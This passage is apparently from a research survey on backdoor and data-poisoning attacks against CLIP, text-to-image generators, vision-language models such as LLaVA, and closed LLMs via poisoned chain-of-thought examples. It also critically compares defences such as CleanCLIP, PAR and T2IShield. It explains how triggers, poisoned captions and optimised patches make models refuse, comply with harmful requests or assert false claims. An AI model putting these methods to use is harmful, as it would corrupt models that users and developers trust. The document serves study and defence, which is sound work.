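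### An attack through prompt learning

Two papers at the 2024 CVPR conference on computer vision are called *BadCLIP*. The one by Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) attacks prompt learning and leaves CLIP's weights and training data unchanged. In prompt learning, a developer replaces the words "a photo of a" with numerical vectors learned from a small set of labelled pictures. Better vectors raise accuracy, and learning them takes much less computation than fine-tuning the whole model. Bai and colleagues assume that a customer pays a dishonest provider to learn the vectors.

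The provider supplies a small network that reads the features of each picture and produces the vectors to put in front of the category names. An honest method called CoCoOp does the same. The attack trains this network, with weights $\theta$, together with a faint noise pattern $\delta$ that will serve as the trigger. For pictures $x$ with true labels $y$ and a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \tilde p_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

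The limit $\epsilon$ on the change to any pixel keeps the noise hard to see. In an ordinary CLIP classifier, a trigger in the picture affects only the image embedding. Here it also changes the vectors placed before every category name, and therefore the text embeddings, so the embeddings of the picture and the target category can move towards each other. Training the network and the noise together from the start worked less well, so the researchers trained the noise alone first.

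Bai and colleagues used 16 pictures per class from each of 11 datasets. The average ASR was 99.52% on the classes in the training data and 99.02% on other classes of the same datasets. Average clean accuracy on the training classes was 79.55%, slightly below CoCoOp's 80.47%. The attack has no poisoning rate because the attacker runs the training and uses the pictures both with and without the trigger. These ASRs therefore can't be compared with those of Singh and colleagues, who assumed an attacker with no control over training.

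A customer might notice lower accuracy on classes that were not in the training data. For pet breeds, accuracy was 84.03% with the backdoor and 97.69% with CoCoOp. For satellite pictures, it was 53.40% with the backdoor, 60.04% with CoCoOp, and 64.05% with the original CLIP and hand-written captions.

### Cleaning a poisoned model with image-text pairs

Retraining CLIP from scratch would cost too much for most users, so several defences fine-tune the poisoned model on a smaller set of clean data. CleanCLIP, from 2023, does this by adding a second loss to the usual one:

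$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}$$

The added loss trains the model to represent each picture similarly to a distorted copy and each caption similarly to a reworded copy. The model thus learns partly from pictures alone and captions alone, which is meant to break the false link between the trigger and the target caption.

Singh and colleagues suspected that this works only if the distortions resemble the trigger. CleanCLIP's distortions are strong, and earlier tests of it had mostly used random noise as the trigger, so they tested it on stripes, triangles and a text watermark. They also developed an alternative, Perturb and Recover (PAR). The table gives ASRs for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, an older type of network. Both methods used 250,000 clean pairs, 1/1,600 as many as in CLIP's original training data.

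| Trigger | Before cleaning | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Faint stripes over the whole picture | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Faint triangles over the whole picture | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Text watermark | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Patch optimised by Liang and colleagues | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

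Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points with either method, for example from 57.6% to 53.0% for the striped patch. All these figures are for a poisoning rate of 0.5%, except in the last row, where Singh and colleagues used a model that Liang and colleagues had poisoned. With the striped patch at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the ASR was 40% after CleanCLIP and 19% after PAR.

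Two further experiments support their explanation. Giving CleanCLIP's extra loss up to 1,000 times its normal weight hardly changed the ASR of the striped patch, even when it lowered clean accuracy. Adding stripes to the set of distortions cut the ASR for faint stripes from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the ASR for the text watermark only fell from 42.4% to 34.6%. A defender would therefore need to know roughly what the trigger looks like, and the attacker can choose another.

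PAR uses no strong distortions. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model while keeping pictures matched with their captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{\text{image}} + S_{\text{text}}\big)$$

Each $S$ is the average squared distance between the new and the old embeddings of the clean data, and it is removed from the loss once it exceeds a threshold of 2.15. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. At the threshold, the average $\cos\alpha$ is $-0.075$, so the new embeddings are on average about perpendicular to the old ones.

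This loss does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Training could apply the same rotation to all image and text embeddings, which could move them far from where they began without changing any similarity between an image and a caption, including the false ones. The ASRs in the table show that training usually damages the backdoor, but the evidence for this is purely experimental.

PAR also worked less well with the vision transformer ViT-B/32, a newer type of image encoder. The striped patch still had an ASR of 50.1% after PAR and 86.8% after CleanCLIP. For the triangles, PAR cut the ASR in classification from 99.7% to 15.9%. It helped much less when the task was to find captions for a picture. A caption for the target still appeared among the top five in 91.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before cleaning.

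Clean pairs are hard to obtain if nobody knows which data is poisoned, so Singh and colleagues also tried 250,000 pairs with pictures from an image generator. For the striped patch in the vision transformer, cleaning with these pairs lowered the ASR to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real pictures, but clean accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%. The lower ASR may partly result from a larger change to the model.

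The same trade-off makes published results for CleanCLIP hard to compare. On the striped patch, Singh and colleagues got an ASR of 89.1% at a low learning rate (the size of each training step) and 16.8% at a rate three times as high, but clean accuracy fell from 55.5% to 49.8%. Settings can also change the ASR with little loss of accuracy. Liang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89.6% for their own attack after CleanCLIP, which Singh and colleagues reduced to 40.1% with better settings at nearly the same clean accuracy. A finding that an attack survives a defence therefore applies only to particular settings, and the researchers who report it often have a reason to want the defence to do badly.

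### Cleaning a model for one task

Zhang and colleagues assume a defender who has only a few clean, labelled pictures for one task, such as a hospital or a factory. Their method, Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning, keeps all of CLIP's weights fixed and adds trainable vectors to the deeper layers of the image encoder. These amount to 0.27% of the model's parameters. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FR}}$$

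The first term is small when the model classifies the clean pictures correctly. The second is the average cosine similarity between the new features and those of the poisoned model, so training pushes the two apart, as in PAR. Only features that help with the task should remain, and a trigger doesn't help to classify clean pictures.

On ImageNet, the method reduced the ASR of Liang and colleagues' attack from 99.83% to 2.76%, whereas CleanCLIP reduced it to 89.70%. For five other attacks, the ASR fell to 0.11% or less. The main comparison did not include the striped patch. Clean accuracy rose from 61.33% to 61.81%, while CleanCLIP lowered it to 57.55%. The accuracy comparison is uneven because the added vectors were trained with ImageNet labels, while CleanCLIP used only general captions. A user who wants CLIP to handle any category would have to repeat the procedure for each new task.

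The same comparison included a simpler method, a linear probe, which discards the text encoder and trains a new classifier on the image embeddings, using clean labels. This cut the ASR of an ordinary patch from 82.69% to 3.05% but hardly affected the optimised patch of Liang and colleagues (99.70%). The ordinary patch seems to rely on a link to the target's caption, which disappears along with the text encoder. The optimised patch also makes a picture resemble real pictures of the target class, so a new classifier trained on those pictures will misclassify it too. Singh and colleagues also note that their backdoors are not effective in systems that use only CLIP's image encoder.

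### Preventing the backdoor during training

A developer who controls the training could try to keep the model from learning the backdoor. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) does this with a language model and needs no clean dataset. The idea is that a caption about a dog implies visible details such as paws or fur, and a trigger patch matches none of them.

1. The language model Vicuna lists 25 visual details for each caption or category, and the method keeps the five that best match the picture.
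2. Training teaches the image encoder to match regions of the picture with these details.
3. A second loss discourages the encoder from paying attention to regions that match none of them.
4. Pairs in which the picture matches the details poorly count for less in the contrastive loss.

Semantic Shield was tested on models trained on two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k, with 0.01% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, a picture with a patch retrieved a caption for the target class as its first result in 90.66% of cases on COCO. CleanCLIP reduced this to 5.35%, and Semantic Shield to 0.9%. For two nearly invisible triggers, Semantic Shield reduced the rate from 100% to 0%. On COCO, the models remained almost as good at finding the right caption for a clean picture. Under the patch attack, the right caption was among the first ten results in 79.46% of cases, down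 from 81.58%. On Flickr30k, the change ranged from a small gain to a loss of about 3.5 points across the three backdoor attacks.

The test used only 100 triggered pictures per attack, and the datasets are far smaller than those normally used to train CLIP. Flickr30k has about 31,000 pictures with five captions each, so poisoning 0.01% of it means about 3 examples if pictures are counted, or 15 if picture-caption pairs are counted. Ishmam and Thomas add that the method may not suit charts or abstract text, for which a language model can't list clear visual details, and that attackers could still target the language model through the captions.

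### Triggers in the caption

All the attacks on CLIP above put the trigger in the picture. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the text and targets people searching for pictures. When a query contains the trigger, the model returns pictures of boats, regardless of the rest of the query. Yao and colleagues argue that text triggers are more durable, because websites crop and compress pictures but usually copy captions unchanged.

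The attack plants the backdoor by pairing pictures of boats with captions about other things and adding the trigger to each caption. The captions otherwise vary, so only the trigger consistently appears with boats. The method picks captions typical of their own class and uses a second model to write more of them. With a rare word as the trigger, the attack needed 20 pictures with five captions each, or about 100 poisoned pairs among a million.

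Unlike Singh and colleagues, they trained CLIP from scratch. When the query contained the rare word, the top result was a boat 92.66% of the time, compared with 0.38% in an unpoisoned model. Adding the same trigger to randomly chosen captions gave 72.13%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the more elaborate method. With an innocuous sentence as the trigger, the elaborate method gave 98.68% and randomly chosen captions gave 64.41%. On a noisier dataset, the attack succeeded 70.62% of the time with the rare word and 79.10% with the sentence.

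| Defence | Rare word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.66% | 98.68% |
| CleanCLIP, after training | 90.66% | 86.63% |
| RoCLIP, during training | 48.21% | 91.15% |
| SafeCLIP, during training | 29.72% | 60.96% |

During training, RoCLIP regularly matches pictures with similar captions from a pool instead of their own captions, and SafeCLIP tries to separate safe pairs from suspicious ones. Yao and colleagues present their attack as bypassing both of these defences and CleanCLIP. That is fair for CleanCLIP, but SafeCLIP removed about two thirds of the rare word's effect. The models were also weak, with a clean accuracy of about 32%, because they were trained on a million pairs, which is very little data for CLIP.

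### Ordinary objects as triggers

The racing stripes mentioned in the first section showed that a trigger can be something already in the picture. In *C^2 ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such pictures with a program that scores how strongly a picture shows a concept such as "clock" or "water". They gave the target label to the 1% of training pictures with the highest score for one concept, without altering the pictures themselves. The attacker in this experiment controls the whole training process, in which a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder learns from labelled pictures.

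Single concepts used as triggers add no pattern to the image, so defences that look for one have nothing to detect. Their attack success rates (ASRs) were 100% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and between 90.0% and 96.4% on two datasets with more categories. Clean accuracy fell by about three points at most. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning as a defence reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% for a visible patch and from 99.6% to 0.2% for Bai and colleagues' attack, but only to 94.0% for the concept trigger.

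Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. On CIFAR-10, "airplane" was both a trigger concept and the target label. A model without a backdoor would already label most of those pictures as airplanes, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often this happens in their main results. The attack also reached 100% with "oven" and "cushion", although CIFAR-10 contains only vehicles and animals. In those cases the model may have learned whatever the scoring program reacts to, which might not look like an oven or a cushion to a person. The results on the larger datasets are better evidence that ordinary content can work as a trigger.

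### BadBone and dormant backdoors

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor meant to stay inactive until the user adapts the model. The experiments use ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP, and the user adapts them through a visual form of prompt learning. The user keeps the downloaded model fixed and learns a frame of pixels to put around every picture, so that a model trained on ImageNet can be used for a different task. Each category of the new task uses the output of an ImageNet category.

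The attacker can't know which frame the user will learn, so the attack imitates the user. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the model fixed, it learns a frame on data similar to the user's.
2. With the frame fixed, it fine-tunes the model on three sets of pictures: framed pictures with a small white patch and the target label, framed pictures without the patch and with correct labels, and ordinary ImageNet pictures.

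Two rounds of this took about 11.5 hours on one graphics card. The results below are for a ResNet-50 model, and the figures in brackets are for the same model without a backdoor.

| New task | ASR | Clean accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.66% (12.44%) | 91.04% (51.58%) |
| House numbers | 99.19% (22.96%) | 93.16% (57.91%) |
| Satellite pictures | 96.92% (10.68%) | 95.48% (75.68%) |

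The poisoned model is much better at the user's task than the unpoisoned one because the attacker has already trained it on similar data. A user who compares the two would probably choose the poisoned model. However, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to about 72%, and anyone who checked it against the published figure could notice the drop.

The attack still worked when the user learned a different form of prompt, such as a patch in a fixed place (an ASR of 97.28% in a smaller model). It also worked when the stand-in data came from another collection of everyday pictures, where the ASR was 97.64% and clean accuracy matched that of a model without a backdoor. When the stand-in data were faces, the ASR was 79.26%, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.50%, about the same as guessing. The attacker therefore has to know roughly what the user will do with the model.

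To show that the patch does nothing before adaptation, Yang and colleagues added it to ImageNet pictures and gave them to the poisoned model without a frame. The model chose the target output for 0.10% of them, the same rate as a clean model. They also report that the clean and the poisoned ResNet-50 both misclassified exactly 24.16% of the patched pictures. But the poisoned model misclassified about 28% of pictures without the patch, so the patch would have had to make it more accurate. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, so the claim that the backdoor is completely dormant needs an independent test.

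According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six models they examined as clean. A third, MNTD, caught one type of model but missed most of the others. A pruning method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. Help Net Security adds that there is no record of the attack in a deployed system, and that the attack depends on the user following the provider's advice on which ImageNet category should stand for each new one.

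### Text-to-image generators

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings that guide each step, and cross-attention determines which parts of the picture each word affects. A word in the prompt can therefore act as a trigger. If training captions containing the word always come with pictures the attacker chose, the model learns to draw those pictures whenever the word appears. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) needed to alter only the text encoder in *Rickrolling the Artist*. Their trigger was a single letter replaced by a look-alike from another alphabet, which a user copying a prompt from a website would hardly notice.

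The best-known poisoning attack on image generators is a borderline case of a backdoor. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) developed *Nightshade*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, to help artists resist companies that use their work without permission. A poisoned picture might look like an ordinary dog and have an accurate caption, but faint changes make the model detect the features of a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the model generates a cat when asked for a dog. Fewer than 100 were enough to corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, because even a huge training set contains relatively few pictures of any one concept.

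*Nightshade* is better described as clean-label poisoning aimed at one concept than as a backdoor, and Shan and colleagues make the same distinction. It resembles the topic backdoor about Joe Biden because the word "dog" sets off the behaviour. But a backdoor is supposed to leave the model's ordinary work intact, while *Nightshade* deliberately ruins ordinary requests for a dog. The damage also spreads to related words such as "puppy".

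*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents SilentBadDiffusion, a backdoor attack that makes an image generator reproduce a copyrighted picture so that the picture's owner can accuse the developer of infringement. The method cuts the picture into recognisable elements, places each in a new scene, and writes a caption with a detailed phrase for that element. No poisoned picture resembles the original closely enough for a copyright filter to catch it. When a prompt combines all the phrases, the model puts the elements back together. A poisoning rate of 0.2% was enough for the attack to work, and more capable models were easier to attack because they combine elements more accurately.

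Cross-attention, which links the words of a prompt to areas of the picture, can also expose a backdoor. Different words normally affect different areas, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *T2IShield* that these areas look alike when a trigger takes over the whole picture. Their method measures this similarity to flag suspicious prompts, tests smaller and smaller parts of the prompt to find the trigger, and then edits the model so that the trigger loses its meaning. Detection reached an F1 score of 88.9%, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They tested the method on two attacks in which a short trigger replaces the content of the picture. In SilentBadDiffusion, each phrase still controls its own part of the picture, so the similarity that T2IShield measures may be absent.

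## Experiments on models that read images and write text

CLIP can match a picture with a caption but can't write one. Vision-language models, such as the open model LLaVA, combine an image encoder with a language model, so a user can ask any question about a picture and get a written answer. An attacker can therefore try to make the model include a false claim in an otherwise fluent description, as well as choose a wrong category. The trigger can be in the picture, the question, or both.

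### Where the backdoor can sit

A typical model has three parts. An image encoder $E$, often taken from CLIP, turns the picture $I$ into vectors. A connecting layer $P$ converts these into a form that the language model can use. The language model then writes the answer $y$ to a question $x$ one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_t p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, P(E(I))\big)$$

Developers teach such a model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on pictures paired with instructions and good answers. They usually freeze the encoder and train the connecting layer, the language model or both. These later parts receive the picture only as the encoder's output, $E(I)$. If a trigger patch hardly changes $E(I)$, they have to learn to give two different answers to almost the same input. When the encoder is frozen, the backdoor must therefore be in the later parts, and the trigger must be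 something that already changes the encoder's output noticeably.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares attacks on these models under one protocol, tests how much the choice of which parts to train affects attack success. The test used LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, a small patch of random noise as the trigger, and a poisoning rate of about 5%. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for three target behaviours.

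| Parts trained | Refuse to answer | Call a car a banana | Describe the Mona Lisa instead of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Connecting layer and language model | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

A backdoor that triggers a simple refusal could be trained into either the encoder or the language model. Changing the encoder worked better for attacks that made the model respond as if it had been given a different picture, while changing the language model worked better for attacks that swapped one object for another in an otherwise normal answer.

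### Scoring free text

A classifier's output can be checked against the target label, but a written answer can express the same idea in many ways. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model identify a banana in every picture that contained the trigger. They counted the attack as successful when the answer was wrong and contained the word "banana". In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, and counted an answer as a success if it named Biden and did not name Trump.

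Keyword searches can't reliably detect a claim such as "this food is healthy", because an answer can make the claim without using those words. For such claims, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. Human raters agreed with GPT-3.5 in 99% of cases, over 270 answers for each of two tasks.

*BackdoorVLM* counts a jailbreak as successful if the answer opens with the same compliant phrase as the poisoned samples. This strict rule can mislead, because a matching opening shows that the model has started to comply, but not that the rest of the answer would help anyone do harm.

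Free text also has no obvious baseline, such as the rate expected from random guessing. For about half of Xu and colleagues' test pictures, an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 described video games as good for physical health. It also met *BackdoorVLM*'s jailbreak rule 35.6% of the time.

Clean accuracy is hard to measure for the same reason. CIDEr, a common score for captions, compares a model's wording with captions written by people. In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA's CIDEr score rose from 106.1 to about 126 after poisoned fine-tuning, and the paper warns that the score can shift a lot when fine-tuning changes a model's style. LLaVA's score on questions about pictures fell from 76.7 to about 75. The comparison model had not been fine-tuned, so neither change isolates the effect of the poison.

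### VL-Trojan and the frozen encoder

Liang and colleagues attacked OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Google DeepMind's Flamingo model. Training changed only the layers that connect OpenFlamingo's CLIP encoder to its language model. The attacker could add samples to the fine-tuning data and knew which encoder the victim used, but could not control training.

The researchers poisoned 116 samples, 0.5% of a dataset of picture descriptions, and tested a 3-billion-parameter model on captioning COCO photographs. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, the attack success rate was 37.30%. With a picture blended faintly into the whole image, it was 30.72%. The researchers attribute these low rates to the frozen encoder, which produced much the same embeddings with and without the trigger.

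Their solution was to design a patch that the encoder would register strongly. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$, $\hat u_i$ its embedding with the patch, and $v_i$ the embedding of its correct caption. They trained a small network to generate a patch that minimises the average of

$$\alpha\big[\cos(\hat u_i, u_i) + \cos(\hat u_i, v_i)\big] - \beta\cos(\hat u_i, \hat u_{i+1})$$

The first term pushes the patched picture away from the original picture and its caption. The second pulls patched pictures towards one another, so that the later layers can connect one compact group with the target answer. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the attack success rate was 88.96% with the first term alone, 16.64% with the second alone, and 96.68% with both, compared with 0.66% for an ordinary patch.

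The full attack also puts a short string of characters in the instruction. With 116 poisoned samples, its attack success rate (ASR) on COCO was 99.82%, and the caption score was 87.19, against 87.17 for a model trained without poison. With 23 poisoned samples, the ASR was still above 80%. The backdoor also carried over between tasks. When the poisoned samples were for spotting differences between two pictures, the ASR on captions was 99.98%.

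The patch's effectiveness depends heavily on the attacker knowing the model's encoder. When Liang and colleagues designed patches on three other CLIP encoders and used them without the text trigger, the ASR was 64.62% with one encoder and about 1% with the other two. Adding the text trigger raised the ASR to at least 97.72% for all three. The text trigger probably accounted for most of the attack's success in the two cases where the patch alone had almost no effect, but the paper gives no ASR for the text trigger alone at that poisoning rate.

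### Shadowcast: clean-label pairs without an added trigger

The poisoned samples in VL-Trojan describe bananas that aren't there. Xu and colleagues used clean-label poisoning instead. To make a model mistake Trump for Biden, they:

1. took pictures of Biden and had a vision-language model describe them;
2. had GPT-3.5 rewrite the descriptions so that they clearly named Biden;
3. altered each picture slightly so that its embedding came close to that of a picture of Trump.

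If $x_d$ is a picture of Biden and $x_o$ one of Trump, the third step looks for a poisoned picture $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p} \|E(x_p) - E(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

A person still sees an image of Biden with a correct description, but the later layers receive an embedding close to that of Trump and learn to respond to it with text about Biden.

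Any unaltered photograph of Trump sets off the attack, so it has no trigger in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues call it data poisoning, and it is a borderline case of a backdoor attack in the same way as *Nightshade*. The poisoning hardly changed the model's performance on two standard tests of answering questions about pictures.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 picture descriptions, freezing the encoder and training low-rank adapters in the language model. With 50 poisoned samples, about 1.4% of the data, more than 95% of answers about Trump named Biden instead. In a second task, more than 80% of answers mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel warning. With 30 poisoned samples, both attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Two further attacks made the model present junk food as healthy and video games as good exercise. On a second model, MiniGPT-v2, all four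 attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time with about 50 poisoned samples.

One experiment tested whether an attacker needs access to the victim's model by using poisoned pictures made with two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, against LLaVA-1.5. The attack was generally weaker, but its success still rose with the number of poisoned samples in seven of the eight combinations of task and source model. The exception was the junk-food attack with pictures made on MiniGPT-v2. The attack can therefore work without access to the victim's model, but less reliably than the figures for 50 samples suggest. When the training pictures were compressed as JPEG files, the attack remained effective in only three of the four tasks.

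### Attackers who control training

TrojVLM, presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024, and VLOOD, from later that year, assume a more powerful attacker who trains the model and then gives it away. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes both as ways to plant a backdoor without the model's original training data, which someone who downloads an open model to tamper with it will rarely have. VLOOD uses data from a different distribution instead. Fine-tuning on such data tends to change how a model answers ordinary questions, which could reveal the tampering.

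Both attacks use an image trigger to insert text into the model's answer. They train only the connecting part, with loss functions designed to preserve performance on clean inputs.

It is unclear how much a special loss function helps. *BackdoorVLM* did not test TrojVLM or VLOOD, but it used ordinary training to teach a similar behaviour, where the model answers correctly and then adds a fixed phrase. With a noise patch as the trigger, the model never added the phrase at a 1% poisoning rate but added it in 98.3% of cases at 5%. The benchmark also includes BadToken, another attack with its own loss functions. When the target was a refusal, BadToken had an ASR of 99.9%, compared with 100% for ordinary training of the same parts of the model, and a lower score on questions about pictures (65.6 against 72.4). The benchmark used the loss weights from the original BadToken paper, and different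 weights might have worked better in this set-up.

### Physical objects in driving scenes

BadVLMDriver, which Ni, Ye and colleagues published in 2024, is a backdoor attack on models that make driving decisions. According to *BackdoorVLM*, it uses a physical trigger to take over the model's decision and needs only poisoned training data. Training changes the connecting layer and the language model. Once the model is in use, an attacker can activate the backdoor by placing an object in the road scene, without access to the vehicle's camera or software.

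A frozen encoder is less of an obstacle to a backdoor attack when the trigger is an ordinary object than when it is a small patch. CLIP can already tell ordinary objects apart, so the later layers don't need a specially designed trigger.

A test on recorded pictures would show only that the model has learned to connect the trigger object with the attacker's chosen response, not that the attack works on a real vehicle. A camera on a moving car records the object from changing distances and angles, and such changes made a physical trigger unreliable in the early experiments with sunglasses. Even when the trigger works, the harm depends on whether the model controls the car directly or another system can reject its decision. *BackdoorVLM* did not include this attack in its comparison, so its results do not show how well the attack works.

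### The same attacks under one protocol

*BackdoorVLM* compares twelve data-poisoning attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters. Each training set had 20,000 clean examples. The poisoning rate was 1% with about 200 poisoned samples and 5% with 1,000. The encoder stayed frozen in the main tests.

At a 1% poisoning rate, text triggers had ASRs above 97% in both models for four of the five target behaviours. For the fifth, calling a car a banana, the ASRs ranged from 18.2% to 77.5%. Results for image triggers varied much more. The table shows the ASRs of three image triggers on LLaVA-1.5 at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%.

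| Target behaviour | Noise patch | Cartoon mixed into the whole picture | Faint wave pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 0.0% → 99.0% | 97.3% → 99.4% | 0.0% → 98.8% |
| Add a fixed phrase | 0.0% → 98.3% | 93.5% → 97.3% | 0.0% → 99.8% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 32.3% → 99.7% | 95.4% → 96.4% | 31.0% → 66.1% |
| Call a car a banana | 17.1% → 71.7% | 70.2% → 77.8% | 25.1% → 68.3% |
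| Describe the Mona Lisa | 0.6% → 65.4% | 93.8% → 98.1% | 8.6% → 92.3% |

At 1%, the noise patch seems to have some success with harmful requests, but the trigger added only about 6 points to an untriggered rate of 26.1%. The paper describes all three triggers as consistently effective at 5%, which is fair for refusals and added phrases but less so for the behaviours where the ASR stayed between 65% and 78%. For the noise patch at 5%, this table reports 71.7% and 65.4%, while the earlier one reports 64.8% and 59.5%, apparently for the same set-up, so differences of a few points mean little.

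With a fixed amount of clean data, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% also raises the number of poisoned examples, so either could explain the higher attack success rate (ASR). Training length also affects the ASR. At a 1% poisoning rate, the noise patch's ASR rose over the first few passes through the data, but further training did not make the patch reliable for behaviours that depend on the image's content.

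These results partly support Liang and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary image triggers fail. A small patch failed when the encoder was frozen and little of the data was poisoned. But under the same conditions, the cartoon succeeded in LLaVA-1.5 when it was blended in at 20% strength, using the method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017. A simple trigger can therefore work with a frozen encoder if it covers enough of the picture. The result also depends on the model. With 1% of the data poisoned, the cartoon made Qwen2.5-VL refuse only 64.3% of the time and add the fixed phrase only 29.9% of the time.

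In the benchmark, LLaVA was trained on samples that contained both of VL-Trojan's triggers, an image patch and a piece of text. The model then refused to answer 100% of the time when it received only the text trigger and 0% of the time when it received only the patch. The text was enough to predict the attacker's answer, so the model could fit the training data without learning the patch. This agrees with the earlier, less clear sign that the attack relied mostly on the text trigger when the attacker did not know the encoder.

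The designed patch still has an advantage over an ordinary one. A further test added training samples with only one of the two triggers and a normal answer, much like Huang and colleagues' negative samples for text models. LLaVA then refused in 98.8% of cases with both of VL-Trojan's triggers and in 9.3% with the text alone, so it had learned to depend on the patch. When the triggers were a word and an ordinary noise patch, it refused in 81.7% of cases with both and in 79.1% with the word alone, so the patch made almost no difference. In Qwen2.5-VL, the ordinary patch did nearly as well as the designed one on this task, so the advantage may be specific to certain models.

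Shadowcast did worst, with an attack success rate of 0% in both models when the aim was to make them call a car a banana. The likely reason, according to *BackdoorVLM*, is that a car and a banana are less alike than the pairs linked in the original experiments, such as two politicians or two dashboard lights. The result weakens any claim that the method can link any two concepts, though it doesn't refute the original figures.

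*BackdoorVLM* tests no defences, and the original papers on VL-Trojan and Shadowcast test none designed to remove backdoors. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers could look for training pictures whose embeddings form a tight group far from the rest, the pattern their own patch creates. They also found that showing the model a few clean worked examples before the question lowered the ASR of ordinary triggers but not of their own trigger.

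### Choosing the target after training

In all the attacks above, the attacker fixes the false answer before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. They pasted many different small pictures into the corners of training images and replaced each caption with a description of the small picture. The model learned to describe whatever is in the corner. The attacker can later choose a new caption, find or generate a picture that fits it, and use a public image encoder to turn that picture into faint noise with similar features.

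The noise trigger had an attack success rate of 86% in LLaVA-1.6 on target captions absent from the poisoned data. A version of TrojVLM with several fixed targets succeeded 97.57% of the time on captions from its training and never on new ones. Lin and colleagues count a success when a separate model rates the output as similar enough to the target caption, using a threshold they chose from their own results. A small visible picture used as the trigger reached 92%, but an unpoisoned model also met the threshold in 43.33% of cases by describing the image it was given. With the noise trigger, the unpoisoned model met the threshold in only 1.67% of cases, so the noise result is much better evidence of a backdoor.

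## Tests on closed commercial models

Outsiders can't edit the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4, but they can still influence its output. They may be able to write part of the prompt, plant text in documents that the model looks up, or upload training examples to the provider's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning changes weights, but only in a separate copy for the customer who uploaded the data. None of the studies in this section poisoned a provider's own training run. In their reported successes against GPT-4, the model as OpenAI had trained it followed malicious text in a prompt, so these results don't show whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in the model that everyone uses.

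The closed models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Their providers have since replaced all of them. Even the most recent test, from 2025, used GPT-3.5.

### False steps in worked examples

A language model often solves hard problems more reliably if the prompt includes a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, tampered with some of these examples. An honest example has a question $q$, reasoning steps $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$ and an answer $a$. A poisoned one has the form

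$$[\,q+t,\;\; x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)},\;\; x^*,\;\; \tilde a\,]$$

where $t$ is the trigger, $x^*$ is an extra step and $\tilde a$ is the answer that follows from it. In the arithmetic tasks, the extra step multiplies the correct result by 2.1, so a problem whose answer is 10 gets the answer 21. The user's question comes after the examples, and if it ends with the trigger, the model is meant to add the same step. The trigger was either a few symbols that look like a face or a rare phrase of two to five words.

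The researchers tested the attack on six sets of problems in mathematics, common sense and letter manipulation. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. In half of the tests, the model answered each question ten times and the researchers took the majority answer, which usually improves accuracy. In 41 of 48 comparisons, this vote did not lower the ASR.

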